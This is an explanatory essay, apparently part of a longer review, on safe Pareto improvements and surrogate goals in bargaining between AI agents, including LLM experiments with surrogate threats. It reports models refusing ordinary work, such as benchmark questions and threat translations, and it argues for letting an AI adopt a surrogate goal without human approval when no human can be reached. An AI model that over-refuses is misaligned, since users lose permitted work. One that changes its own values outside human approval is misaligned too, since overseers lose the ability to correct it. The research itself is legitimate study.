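Parties may reject an arrangement that would benefit all of them because each fears that agreeing will weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when this fear is justified. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before acting. Each chooses the program that looks best given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other player.

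In one example, two people let AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. Each person may expect the other's assistant to give way, and so use one that always chooses their own favourite slot. If both do this, they never meet.

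A renegotiation program starts from the same demand. If the other program is also willing to renegotiate, their demands would clash, and both propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they adopt that improvement. Otherwise, each sticks to its original demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if a player is certain that others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, then by its own beliefs it does at least as well with some renegotiation added to its program as without it.

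But the two sides might propose different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome in the overlap that they cannot improve for both players. Under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program whose set is large enough to guarantee everyone at least the payoff from their own least favourite efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each person 1 instead of 0.

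The same reasoning applies to Alice's button. Suppose the only efficient outcomes are that Bob pays $1,000 or that Alice makes no threat. Bob's worst efficient outcome leaves him with $9,000, and Alice's leaves her with $10,000. If her program is set to press the button unless he pays, and his is set to refuse, they could fall back on an outcome in which Bob burns $1,000 and Alice doesn't press the button. Neither ends up better off than if they had given in at the start, but both do better than if she had pressed the button.

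How much the guarantee protects Bob depends on which deals are possible. If he could pay any amount up to $10,000, the efficient outcomes would include one in which he hands over everything, and the guarantee would be no better for him than having the button pressed. It would still protect him from anything worse than handing over everything. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their assumptions cannot support a stronger guarantee, because players may fail to agree on any further improvement.

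The assumptions are strong. Players choose their programs independently, know all the payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. Each is certain that the other won't respond to a larger set of acceptable fallbacks by making its own set less favourable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three researchers worked, points out that agents might react to cruder signals, such as whether their opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do. It adds that the published method offers its fallback too freely, which leaves it open to exploitation, though making the offer conditional appears to fix this.

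### Bargaining harder because conflict is cheap

In the last example, the fallback makes threatening Bob less risky for Alice. If he pays 20% of the time, she loses $200 on average by threatening him with the button alone. With the fallback, a refusal no longer costs her $500, so she gains $200 on average. An agreement to soften conflict could therefore lead Alice to make threats she would not otherwise have made.

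Targets are similarly tempted. Once Alice is only threatening to burn her own money, Bob loses nothing when his representative refuses to pay. He would save $600 on average by secretly replacing the representative with one that never pays, while Alice would go from gaining $400 on average to losing $500. If she suspects this, she will go back to threatening to press the button, and if Bob's new representative still refuses to pay, she may press it.

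The Center compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It cites the researcher Vojtech Kovarik's objection that the usual framing of safe Pareto improvements is unrealistic because it compares two ways of playing a game and holds everything else fixed. People who know that conflict has become less harmful may choose more aggressive representatives. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if agents that refuse surrogate threats earn more for their owners, other people will tend to copy them.

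One reply is that Bob can commit not to change how his representative bargains. That works if he makes one isolated decision and others can verify it, but it's harder if he trains and replaces AI systems over many years. Another is for Bob to give the representative the surrogate goal first, then let it make all later bargaining decisions without his interference. The representative minds the surrogate threat as much as Bob minded the original one, so it has no wish to be reckless.

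The meaning of "bargaining no harder than before" is also unclear. The Center distinguishes two standards. The weaker one requires that an agent's demand not depend on whether the other side agrees to soften conflict, so an agent that demands 60% of some resource either way meets it. But if that agent would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the other side would not agree, its belief that conflict would be mild has still made it more aggressive, and it fails the stricter standard. The Center has not settled whether agents need to meet the stricter standard.

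Oesterheld also points out that showing a surrogate goal is better than an agent's default behaviour does not show that it is better than every alternative. For example, Bob might do even better by committing never to pay anyone. DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach partly addresses this problem, because players can add renegotiation to whatever program they would otherwise have chosen, including one that never pays.

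### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, report what they describe as the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with several versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. A third version contains a pointless threat, which the model should ignore. The aim was for the model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had to the ordinary one.

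The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The third method used three prompts. The first prompt asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, the second translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and the last asked for a response to the translation. The last prompt therefore didn't reveal that the real threat was harmless. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers also trained the model to translate.

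They sampled each model's response 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. They also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but the model could prevent money from burning.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering directly | Poor | Over 10 percentage points |
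| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three separate prompts | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-prompt method because it had the fewest side effects. It left scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming almost unchanged, whereas the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because it refused more questions. However, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats under the three-prompt method that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

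The experiments show that a model can learn to treat two kinds of threat alike, at least when each harmless threat has an obvious harmful counterpart and the only choices are to give in or refuse. A surrogate goal is meant to make threateners switch targets, but the experiments do not test whether they would. The researchers also had to adjust the models' default behaviour. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

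The Center plans to test whether newer models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. Developers could also rule them out by accident, for example with the seemingly prudent rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed all humans, the surviving AIs could not get approval to adopt surrogate goals. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when an AI cannot consult a human.

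### Surrogate goals at a distance

None of these works examines in detail whether surrogate goals could deflect threats between agents who never meet, so any answer has to be inferred from the conditions the method requires. Baumann's remarks on simulation and updateless agents suggest it might work in principle. If Alice can predict Bob well enough to know that he would give in to a threat of suffering, she may also be able to predict, without any announcement from him, that he would respond the same way to a harmless substitute.

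The method looks much weaker if Alice knows only what agents like Bob tend to care about. She might be confident that many distant agents hate suffering, but she could hardly guess that one of them has a policy about platinum spheres of a particular size. So the threats that require the least knowledge of their targets would be the hardest to deflect.

This problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. Baumann considers a family whose members all want one of them to live but each adopt a different surrogate goal. A death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one member's surrogate goal affects only that member, so an extorter may prefer the death threat. Likewise, if a million distant agents all hate suffering, Alice can threaten them all with a single act that creates suffering. If each had chosen its own surrogate goal, she would need up to a million separate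 harmless acts to put the same pressure on them.

The million agents would do better if they shared a surrogate. Baumann suggests that agents who cannot communicate might need an option that stands out to all of them. One candidate is for the threatener to waste as many of her own resources as she would have used to carry out the harm. This resembles the money burning in the experiments and involves no arbitrary details such as the size of a sphere. Agents who reason alike might converge on it, but each might prefer a less common surrogate, hoping to receive fewer threats.

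In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, players choose their policies independently, as distant agents who cannot observe each other must. But the players can read each other's code exactly, while distant agents would have to work out each other's policies by reasoning alone. Alice would need to know how often Bob gives in to ordinary threats, and that he would give in just as often to harmless ones. If she doubted that harmless threats would work as often, she would have no reason to switch to them. Distant agents could hardly predict a human in such detail, so a human would gain little from adopting a surrogate goal for this purpose.
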